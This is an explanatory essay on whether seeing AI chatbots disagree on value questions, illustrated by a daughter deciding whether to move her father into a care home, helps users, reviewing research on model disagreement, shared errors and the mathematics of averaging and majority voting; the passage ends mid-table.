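# Does disagreement between AI models on value questions help or hurt people who consult several?

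## What does it mean to consult several models on a value question?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text. Several companies offer chatbots, often free, so a person can put one question to two or three and compare the answers. If the answers differ on a question of fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, a reference book will settle the matter. A value question is about what is good, right, fair or worth choosing, and facts alone do not settle it. Cross-model disagreement occurs when models give different recommendations, or different reasons, in answer to the same question. When models disagree on a value question, a person has no agreed answer to check them against, and few experiments have tested whether seeing the disagreement improves or worsens people's judgment.

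Suppose a woman's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. He follows the news, manages his own money and has told her he will not go into a care home. She asks three AI models whether she should arrange the move anyway. One answer (the safety answer) is yes, because the next fall could kill him and safety comes first. Another (the respect answer) is no, because he understands the risk and it is his life. The third (the waiting answer) is to bring in help at home and an alarm for now, and to reconsider if he has another bad fall or starts to have trouble making everyday decisions. The three models are her panel, the set of AI advisers whose answers she sees on this question.

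The daughter is invented, but her situation is ordinary. In *Please listen to me*, Adekpedjou, Stacey and colleagues (2018) questioned 31 older people in Quebec who had recently faced this decision and 48 caregivers who had made it for someone with cognitive impairment. About 65% of the older people had wanted to stay at home, but about 32% did.

### Three questions in one

The safety answer rests on the factual claim that he would be safer in a care home, which the figures support less than one might expect. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents a year in English care homes, an average of more than one each. *Factors associated with falls among older adults living in institutions* (2013) reports that fall rates in nursing homes are over twice those outside. This doesn't show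 that moving makes people fall, because frail people are the ones who move, and the same paper notes that residents have more risk factors. Still, the raw comparison does not support a daughter's assumption that a care home prevents falls.

Perhaps "safer" means that somebody would find him if he fell. *Inability to get up after falling* (2008) followed a small group of people over 90 for a year and recorded 265 falls, 217 of them when the person was alone. Even in sheltered housing, the person was alone in 58 of 62 falls. So whether he would fall less and whether help would come sooner are separate factual questions, and an answer can be right about one and wrong about the other. Better data could in principle settle both.

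How much of her own sleep, work and marriage the daughter is prepared to give up to keep her father at home, and how she weighs his safety against his anger, depend on her own values, which no data can settle. For *How people with dementia and their families decide about moving*, Lord, Livingston and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 people with dementia and family carers around the time of such a decision. The interviewees were balancing familiar surroundings, the family's wish to keep the person at home, the reduction of risk, and the health of both the carer and the person cared for. People often don't know how much each consideration matters to them until they have to decide. This is the reason for the idea of a considered judgment, the view a person would hold after learning the relevant facts and weighing the main reasons on each side. *Development of a decision guide to support the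 elderly in decision making* (2016) calls staying or moving a "preference-sensitive" decision. That is a fair description, but it leaves open whether the father's or the daughter's preference should count.

The remaining questions are about what is right, regardless of what the daughter thinks. May she override her father's refusal when he understands what he is refusing? What does a child owe a parent, and does that include obedience? She could be sure that her own peace of mind matters most to her and still wrong him by acting on that priority.

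Some philosophers deny that there is any such further matter to get right. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) described a pupil in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French. The pupil had most of the facts. Staying would certainly help his mother, while the journey to England might end in a Spanish camp or an office job. That difference in certainty did not settle the choice, and neither did Christian doctrine, since "love your neighbour" does not specify which neighbour. Sartre thought there was no existing value for the pupil to discover that would settle it. Other philosophers disagree. Either way, a person who asks three models what she *should* do is usually asking about more than what she would like to do.

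Models on a panel can disagree about any of these parts, and their recommendations alone do not show which. The safety answer and the respect answer might agree on every fact about falls and differ only on whether the father's refusal settles the question. The respect answer and the waiting answer both keep him at home this year, but for reasons that would lead to different recommendations once his mind starts to go. A tally of two against moving him now and one in favour hides these differences.

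### Why the answers differ, and how many people see them

Companies build their models from different data and by different methods. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, traces a chatbot's character to its developer's choices. The developer selects the writing for the initial training, then fine-tunes the model, training it further towards the kind of answer the company wants. It adds system prompts, which are standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Many developers also publish a "constitution" or "model spec", a document describing the values and priorities they train the model to show. A document that stresses an adult's right to take his own risks would probably produce a different answer about the father from one that stresses preventing physical harm.

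The user's history with each model can also make their answers differ. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, had ten regular users of several models keep a diary for four days, and some stuck with a favourite because it already had their history. If the daughter has spent months telling one chatbot how tired she is and opens the other two for the first time, the three are not answering quite the same question.

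There are few good figures on how many people are in a position to see a disagreement like hers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's chart of the results by service, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), gives 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI and smaller shares for three others. Since the seven shares add up to 116% of adults but only about half of adults use any chatbot, at least 18% or so of adults, more than a third of users, must use two or more.

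That figure is a minimum for people who ever use several, and the minimum for a single week is much lower. In a March poll of 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 50% had used at least one service that week, while the shares for each service sum to about 85%. By the same arithmetic, at least about 7% of adults used two or more that week, though the true number could be much higher. Some of the overlap is also accidental, since 47% of Gemini's users had seen it as a summary at the top of their search results.

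Surveys of enthusiasts give far larger numbers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two models in the past six months, and 53% at least three. They recruited mostly through technology forums, and four in five of their respondents used AI daily. *LLMartini* (2025) reports that 93% of its respondents used two or more models and 72% turned to a model more than five times a day. Because both samples consist largely of heavy users, we can't infer much about the daughter from either figure.

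*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of weekly users turn to chatbots for personal support, which includes help with important decisions. A quarter use them for deeper conversation, for example about religion and morality. The 2,002 respondents came from an online panel on which 93% had tried a language model, so its weekly users may be keener than most. In the American survey, one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support.

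None of these surveys counts the people who take one value question to several models, and the diaries give some reason to think they are fewer than the totals suggest. Pyo and colleagues found that every participant kept one main model and brought in others as needed, often to check facts or catch errors at work. One participant pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT to start a debate between them, but this was also for work. In personal matters, participants mostly stayed with one model, and one thought asking an AI for personal counsel was a waste of time. A sample of ten people in their twenties is too small and narrow to establish a pattern, but it is at least plausible that people get second opinions on facts and take their family troubles to a single familiar chatbot.

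### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that varied answers correct one another and give a person more reasons to consider. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, draw two mechanisms from research on human advisers. Independent advisers make different random errors, which tend to cancel when someone combines their opinions, and advisers who draw on different information fill one another's gaps. The daughter might learn from one answer that people still fall in care homes, and from another about an option she had not considered, an alarm and a daily visit.

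Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar hope from the opposite starting point. They argue that a single polished answer replaces the user's own thinking and narrows the views she meets. They propose an interface with several personas, but these usually all run on one underlying model, so using it differs from consulting several models. Their review argues for this interface without testing it, and they criticize researchers for evaluating such systems mostly with automated scores or expert raters and seldom with actual users.

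The sceptical hypothesis is that disagreement does harm, in two ways. It may confuse the daughter, who reads three competent answers that point in three directions, concludes that nobody knows, and puts off the decision. Or it may let her choose the answer she already wanted. Psychologists call the general habit of choosing sources or answers that fit one's existing beliefs selective exposure. Suppose she is exhausted and has half decided on the care home. If she had asked one model and got the respect answer, she would have had to argue with it, at least in her head. With three, she can skip to the safety answer and feel that she has done her research.

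Lord and colleagues found some evidence for both hypotheses among human advisers. Talking with family usually helped the carers but sometimes made the tensions worse. Each hypothesis may therefore hold for different people, or for different parts of the question. Errors can cancel in estimates of fall rates because there is a correct number. It is much less clear what would cancel in three opinions about what a child owes a father. The panel's only information about the daughter's own values is what she has typed. Tsuchiya and Baba tested their version on 348 people who predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices, with simple statistical models as the advisers. That is evidence about factual questions and simulated advisers, and it applies to the rest of the daughter's problem only by analogy.

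### Five standards of help

Whether the panel "helps" her depends on what one counts as help, and there are at least five candidates:

1. More accurate beliefs about the facts. She knows more than she did about falls at home and in care homes.
2. Closer fit with her considered judgment. What she decides is nearer to what she would decide if she knew the facts and had weighed the main reasons.
3. Better understanding of the reasons. She can state the case for each option, including the ones she rejects, in terms its defenders would accept.
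4. Confidence that matches the strength of the case. If the question is close, she feels that it is close.
5. A decision that remains her own. She made it, on reasons she can give, and did not simply hand it over.

A single outcome can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose the daughter reads everything carefully, gets the fall figures right, and understands the case for all three answers, but is so torn that she does nothing until her father falls again and a hospital decides for her. Her beliefs and understanding improved, but she didn't make the decision. Suppose instead that she immediately accepts the safety answer and books a room that afternoon. Nobody pushed her, so the decision is hers in one sense, but she is far surer than the case warrants. She might also simply go with the two answers that keep him at home. That could be the choice she would have reached after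 long reflection, but she still couldn't explain it to her brother.

Studies of real housing decisions, with human advisers and no AI, show the same thing. In Adekpedjou and colleagues' Quebec sample, about twice as many older people wanted to stay at home as did, so at least three in ten did not get the home they preferred. Yet 93% of all the older people reported an active or shared role in the decision, and the median regret score was 10 out of 100. A researcher who measured only regret would call these good decisions and miss the worrying gap between what people wanted and what they got.

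Ownership of a decision can also be measured, at least roughly. *Shared Decision-Making Training for Home Care Teams to Engage Frail Older Adults* (2022) used a five-point scale from "I made the decision" to "the health care professionals made the decision". The same scale could be adapted by replacing "the health care professionals" with "the chatbots".

All five standards are about helping the person who asks. They include the father only as someone the daughter ought to think about. Her decision can be well informed, calmly held and entirely her own, and still wrong him. To score whether it wrongs him, a researcher would first have to take a side on the value question.

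### Compared with what?

To judge whether consulting three models helped the daughter, we should compare it with asking the one model she would otherwise have used. That model would have given her the safety answer, the respect answer or the waiting answer, depending on which app was on her phone, and she might never have learned that the others existed. The three conflicting answers don't have to be more useful than an ideal adviser, which she was never going to get, or the best of the three models, which she couldn't have identified beforehand.

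Three answers contain more text and more arguments than one, and a single model asked to argue both sides would also supply some of that extra material. To attribute any effect to the disagreement itself, an experimenter would have to keep the amount of material roughly equal.

Consulting several models can also be compared with consulting none, but people who ask no model usually still get advice. The daughter could talk to her brother, a doctor and perhaps a friend who went through the same thing last year. Enock and Margetts found that 38% of people trust chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, and that on most topics people trust experts, friends and family more. An hour with three chatbots might replace one of those conversations or prepare her for it.

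Tsuchiya and Baba built both comparisons into their experiment. Each participant made a prediction alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and predicted again. The first prediction shows what the person would have done without advice, and the group with one adviser shows what a single AI adds. A researcher could record the daughter's first leaning the same way. But the income and reoffending records included the true outcomes, and no such record exists to show whether changing her mind about her father moved her in the right direction.

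## How much do models disagree on values, and how independent are they?

Whether the daughter's three models would give her three different answers depends a good deal on how contested her question is. Models disagree on most questions that researchers write to divide them, but they agree on about four in five when researchers mix easy dilemmas with hard ones. The studies below all tested real models, and most asked value questions. However, the best evidence on correlated error, the tendency of advisers to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, comes from factual questions.

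### How often models split

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had language models write a user request that sets the two values against each other. They then tripled the total by adding slanted versions, in which the user has already taken a side. One user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. In a case about whether a father should move, a neutral request might ask how to weigh his safety against his independence, while a slanted one might ask for a letter telling him that the move is settled, without mentioning his wishes.

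Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. The researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible responses to each request, from 0 (opposes a value as strongly as possible) to 6 (favours it as strongly as possible). An automated step then matched each real answer to a point on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) on whichever of the two values divided the models more. They treated 1.5 or above as high, which is the result if six models score 1 and six score 4. If eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a single outlier is rarely enough for a question to count as high disagreement.

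At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of some 300,000 scenarios, or nearly three quarters. Most of the models diverged on more than 70,000, nearly a quarter. These figures don't give the odds that two chatbots will disagree about an ordinary question, because every scenario forces a trade-off by design and most have a user pushing for one side. Twelve models also make 66 pairs that could disagree, while the daughter's panel makes only three. Some of the disagreement is about whether to do what the user asks. When a grieving user wanted a letter in a dead father's voice, three Claude models declined while others complied, which shows a difference in values but didn't give anyone conflicting advice about what to do.

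Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models from five companies for yes-or-no verdicts on an easier mix of 100 scenarios, based on classic thought experiments and current controversies. All five gave the same verdict on 79. They agreed, for example, that one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The 21 disputed scenarios included variants that involve pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, torture to find a ticking bomb, harmless taboo violations, gene editing of human embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. Philosophers dispute most of these too. Five models make ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four agree in a 3–2 split. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed on the disputed scenarios, which implies that about 15 of the 21 were 4–1 splits.

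The figure of 79 may overstate how much the models would agree on unfamiliar questions. Trolley problems are common in textbooks and blogs, and models have very probably learned the usual answers along with the questions.

Madur also tested whether models agreed more in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a question before answering. On the disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Ten scenarios moved towards agreement, four moved away and seven did not change. In four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, a model now dissented. The evidence that reasoning increases agreement is suggestive at best. Madur reports that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and the amount of reasoning varied widely between providers' settings. Questions chosen because models disagreed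 on them will also tend to show somewhat less disagreement on a second try, regardless of what changed in between.

People also disagree on moral questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them chose the same action only about two thirds of the time. Disagreement between models therefore doesn't by itself show that one of them has malfunctioned.

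### Agreement in verdicts and agreement in reasons

Models can describe a problem differently and still give similar advice, so counting verdicts misses much of their disagreement. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found roughly this pattern for relationship troubles. Four inexpensive models sorted 11,565 posts from a Reddit advice forum into 70 categories, and all four picked the same category for only 17.8% of them. In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model filed this under violated boundaries. The others chose unequal effort, a disapproving family and family conflict. The 17.8% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because unanimity is hard to reach with 70 overlapping labels. But the models often disagreed on the important question of whether a post described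 harm or ordinary friction.

The models' advice was more uniform. Van Nuenen scored how strongly the wording of their advice, and of the highest-voted human comment on each post, pointed towards leaving a partner. The human comments scored 0.58 and the four models between 0.20 and 0.40. Uncertainty about what was going on in the relationship does not seem to explain the gap. On the 891 posts that all four models had classed as harmful, the human comments scored 0.64 and the models 0.39, with the models offering sympathy where commenters told people what they could do.

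Reddit's voters reward blunt verdicts, so these commenters are probably bolder than most friends would be, and they may often be wrong. The comparison can't show whose advice was better, but it does show that four models from four companies were all more cautious than the commenters. A user who compared only the models would have seen their differences and missed the caution they shared. Some of that caution is a default that instructions can change. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommending a break-up shrank by 38%.

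*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured verdicts and reasons separately on 500 short moral cases. Three people and several models judged each case, including three frontier models (the most advanced of their time): Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. On average, two frontier models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, about as often as two people did (88%).

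The pattern was different for the reasons behind these judgments. Each person or model that judged an everyday act wrong also chose one or more principles it broke from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one chose harm and honesty and the other chose harm and justice, the overlap would be one third. The average overlap was 0.687 between frontier models, 0.420 between people, and 0.350 between people and models.

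On this evidence, a second model would give the daughter fewer new reasons than a second person would, which matters if she wants to understand the case for each option. The comparison included only five human annotators, but they shared a broadly Central European background, which should, if anything, have made their reasons more alike. A more serious worry is that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. In Madur's experiment, turning reasoning on changed the ethical theory a model cited in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1% to 9%.

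### Where companies differ

In the scenarios that divided the twelve models most, Zhang and colleagues found fairly consistent patterns by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. For some other values, such as business effectiveness, individual models differed a lot but showed no clear pattern by company.

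*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from six companies with a sample of the American public. The study uses moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others sort moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models read 116 short descriptions of behaviour and rated how wrong each behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 4. In one breach of loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models ranked the foundations roughly as the public did. They differed most from the public on loyalty, where they gave lower ratings, and OpenAI's models gave especially low ones. Overall, models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the public than the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

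Kirgis tested no models from after early 2025, so the order of the companies may well be out of date, but the finding that they differ in some such way is more likely to still hold. This matters for the daughter's question because what people owe a parent is partly a matter of loyalty, and a model that gives loyalty little weight may treat her father like any other adult with rights and risks.

Different training presumably accounts for much of the disagreement between companies' models, but Zhang and colleagues also point to the companies' model specs. They had three models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec. All five answers fell short in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed sharply. The researchers think the spec sometimes requires incompatible things, such as assuming the user's best intentions and withholding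 dangerous information, so training sends mixed signals and each model resolves the conflict in its own way. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and the three checking models often disagreed about what the spec required.

Models from the same company can also disagree on values. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found about 26,000 scenarios on which OpenAI's models sharply disagreed with one another. A person who asks two models from one company may find that they disagree as much as models from rival companies do.

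### Telling a lasting difference from noise

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the daughter could ask one model the same question twice and get two different answers. Before she concludes that two models differ, she would need to know how much each model's answers vary when the question is repeated.

Suppose that in fresh conversations model A recommends the care home nine times in ten and model B seven times in ten. If she asks each of them once, they will disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Two runs of A would disagree 18% of the time and two runs of B 42%, an average of 30%, so only 4 of the 34 points reflect a difference between the models. In general, this excess equals the square of the gap between the two rates, here 0.2 squared. If the rates were nine in ten and one in ten, the models would disagree with each other 82% of the time and each would disagree with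 itself 18% of the time, so a single comparison would usually be informative.

In Madur's experiment, models rarely changed their verdicts when a scenario was repeated or reworded. Each model answered all 100 scenarios three times, and its verdict varied on at most 7. Every model also gave the same verdict to the original and reworded versions of at least nine in ten scenarios. However, Madur had set randomness to zero for three of the five models, so a chatbot in ordinary use may vary more.

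The form of the question can matter far more. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models with 20 moral dilemmas. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others whether it opposed the same course, so a coherent respondent who says yes to one should say no to the other. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly all questions of both kinds. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, without favouring a particular word. Reasoning reduced some of these effects and left others in place. The effects were strongest where a model's own view was close to balanced, which is where a person would most want a second opinion.

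If the daughter asks one chatbot "Should I move him?" and another "Should I let him stay at home?", both may say yes. She would think the models disagreed, when only her questions differed. Asking in a different language can have a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that moral ratings varied more across nine languages when a scenario was ambiguous than when it spelled out the circumstances.

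Even so, the models' views are fairly stable. Huang also had them rate each course of action on numerical scales in 24 different forms, and the ratings moved fairly little from one form to another. When the models could answer in their own words, they committed to a course 97.5% of the time, and their choices matched the ratings closely. Gemini 3 Flash was a real outlier, as its ratings ordered the dilemmas differently from the other models' ratings and did so consistently across forms. A difference between models is therefore probably stable if it remains when the user repeats the question in new conversations, reverses what it proposes, and asks for a free-text answer instead of a yes or no. Few people will do all that for a family decision, but pasting the same open-ended question into each chatbot is easy and removes much of the problem.

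### Errors and leanings that models share

Models can correct one another only if they make different mistakes, and on factual questions they make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time by chance. Across 71 models, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may well grow as models improve.

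Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. This task is a little closer to a value question because it is partly a matter of judgment. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in strongly correlated ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies (0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation). The correlation was not clearly different for pairs from the same company.

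Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items of a test with known answers, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel carried about as much information as two judges with unrelated errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They read 15 models' judgments of true and false claims from the models' internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the same activity another way. If all three of the daughter's chatbots tell her that care homes prevent falls, their agreement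 is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

Value questions have no answer key, so researchers can't count errors and have instead measured how similar models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The requests came from a collection in which more than half are for creative writing. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

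Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those scores need a better baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In their tests, even answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request were typically 70% to 72% similar. They found some similarity beyond that level, but neither team collected human answers for comparison. The objection is even stronger for value questions. The safety answer and the respect answer both discuss a father, his falls and a care home, so the software might well score them as similar even though they recommend opposite things.

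Comparisons with people are more useful. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten frontier models had nearly identical value profiles, both on a standard questionnaire and in their choices in scenarios, while people varied widely. The models' ranking of values was close to the average human ranking. A panel of models would then resemble several typical people more than a real crowd, which includes people with minority values. This is compatible with the splits that Zhang and colleagues found, because models can rank broad values such as security and kindness in the same order and still disagree when a request puts two narrow values in close conflict. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the morals that models draw from stories. These varied less across languages than people's did, with more emphasis on security and benevolence and less on power and pleasure.

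Shared training material is a likely cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many companies may use the same large collections of web text, and van Nuenen suspects that safety training also contributes. The shared leaning also has a political side. On average, the models in Kirgis's study rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the public did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Moral foundations theory associates this pattern with American liberals.

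A person who compares models only with one another cannot see a tendency they all share. Machidon and colleagues found one that could affect the daughter. In their cases about duties and excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, at 27% of mentions. Models cited it far less often, and cited harm, respect and justice more. Suppose the daughter promised her father that he would never go into a care home. All three models might give that promise little weight, and comparing their answers would not show her that her brother would put it first.

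## When does combining several opinions improve accuracy?

Parts of the daughter's problem have right answers, such as how many weeks families in her area wait for help at home, or whether a falls alarm would work in the garden. When her models disagree about these, she can combine their answers by a fixed rule, for example by averaging the numbers or going with the majority. This is called aggregation, and mathematicians understand fairly well when it works. The experiments below also used questions with right answers. Those on combining language models tested real models, while the psychology research at the end is mostly about human advisers.

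### Why the average beats a typical answer

Suppose the three models estimate the wait at 4, 6 and 8 weeks, and it is really 5. Their average is 6, which is off by one week. Statisticians usually score estimates by squared error, so an error of three weeks counts nine times as much as an error of one. The models' squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67, while the squared error of their average estimate is 1. The difference, 2.67, equals the variance of the three estimates, which is the average of their squared distances from 6 (4, 0 and 4).

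This holds for any set of numbers. Call the truth θ, each answer x, and the average of the answers c. Each model's error splits into two parts:

x − θ = (x − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring gives

(x − θ)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Now average this over all the models. The middle term disappears, because the distances of a set of numbers from their own average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

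(c − θ)² = average of (x − θ)² − average of (x − c)²

In what the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Error here is squared error, and diversity is the variance of the individual estimates. Variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever those estimates differ.

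If the true wait is 9 weeks, the squared error of the average is 11.67 − 2.67 = 9. The spread has not changed, but the average now misses by three weeks instead of one. The daughter can see only the spread, so she cannot tell from the disagreement alone how close the average is.

Under the theorem, the average can become less accurate even as disagreement grows. Suppose the true wait is 5 weeks again, but the third model answers 14 instead of 8. The variance rises from 2.67 to 18.67, and the average moves to 8, so its squared error rises from 1 to 9. The average got worse because the models' own average squared error rose by more than the variance. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) repeats a warning from the theorem's critics that none of its three quantities can change while the other two stay fixed. It also cites forecasting data in which wider spread went with larger collective error.

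The theorem also guarantees only that the average will do at least as well as a typical member. When the true wait was 9, the model that answered 8 did much better than the average. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to using the theorem to argue for deferring to the average opinion. The objection seems right to the extent that someone has good reason to think one source is better than the rest.

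The gain from averaging also depends on how errors are scored. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) use "bracketing" for estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. If error is measured as distance from the truth, averaging the estimates gives a smaller error than the models' average error only when bracketing occurs. If the true wait is 5 weeks, the models' average error is 1.67 weeks, and the error of their averaged estimate is 1 week. If the true wait is 9 weeks, all the models guess too low, and both errors are 3 weeks. If only an exact answer counts, averaging can be worse than picking a model at random. For example, if one model prices an alarm at £20 a month, another prices it at £60, and one of them is right, the average of £40 is wrong.

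### Why a majority can beat its members

Yes-or-no answers are usually combined by majority vote rather than averaged. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be more accurate than its individual members. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, it is right 83.7% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more are added.

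By the same arithmetic, a panel's majority is less accurate than a single member when the members are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions, that voters are competent and that they are independent, are in tension. Suppose, for example, that four questions in five are ordinary, and each adviser gets 80% of them right. The fifth is misleading, perhaps because an outdated answer is widespread online, and each adviser gets only 30% of those right. Each adviser therefore averages 70%. The advisers' errors are independent within each type of question, but the advisers are not competent on the misleading ones. A majority of three is right 76% of the time, and a majority of five 79%. Adding more advisers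 raises this to only about 80%, because a very large panel gets nearly every misleading question wrong.

### The cost of shared errors

An estimate, as Yaniv (2012) describes it, is the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias. Averaging works on the random part. Page's formula for the expected squared error of an average of n estimates keeps the parts separate:

B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

Here B is the average bias, V is the variance of a single estimate's random error, and C is the covariance, which measures how much the random errors move together. Only V/n shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

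Suppose each model's estimate of the wait has a random error with a variance of 4, and all the models learned from an old figure that is three weeks too low. One model has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging five models with independent random errors reduces this to 9.8. If their random errors are correlated at 0.6, the covariance is 2.4 and the expected squared error of the average is 11.72. The shared bias contributes 9 to each of these totals, and averaging more models with the same bias would not reduce it.

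There is a handy way to express the cost of correlation. If r is the average correlation between the advisers' errors, n advisers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0 this equals n, and when r is 1 it equals one. Five advisers correlated at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. No panel with that correlation, however large, can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds a caveat: for raw errors, the formula is exact only when all the advisers' errors have the same variance. It also leaves out shared bias, so "1.5 independent advisers" may still be a flattering description.

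A panel can improve accuracy even when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 across 21 judges. By the formula, they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge on it. Many of the 21 came from the same model families, and within a family the correlation was 0.53. Adding another version of a model already on the panel helped little.

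### What happens when researchers combine language models

Engineers have long used this principle in software. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, which are simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of tests. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba took the simulated advisers for their experiment from a random forest. Engineers can make the trees differ on purpose, but someone who combines ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has to rely on whatever differences the companies happened to produce. The measurements of correlated error suggest that these differences are smaller than you would expect from the number of brands.

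On exam questions, a majority vote among many models tends to be no more accurate than the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions. The majority vote was right 88.0% of the time and the best model 88.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the majority vote scored more than six points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

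*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI judges on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time. Voting rules that gave some judges more weight than others recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

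Aggregation looks bad in these results because the vote is compared with the best model, which nobody can identify until the answers are marked. The published scores also give the accuracy of an average model on each panel, which is a fairer comparison for someone who would otherwise have asked whichever model was available.

| Task | Source | Average model | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
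| Medical exams, 12 models | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
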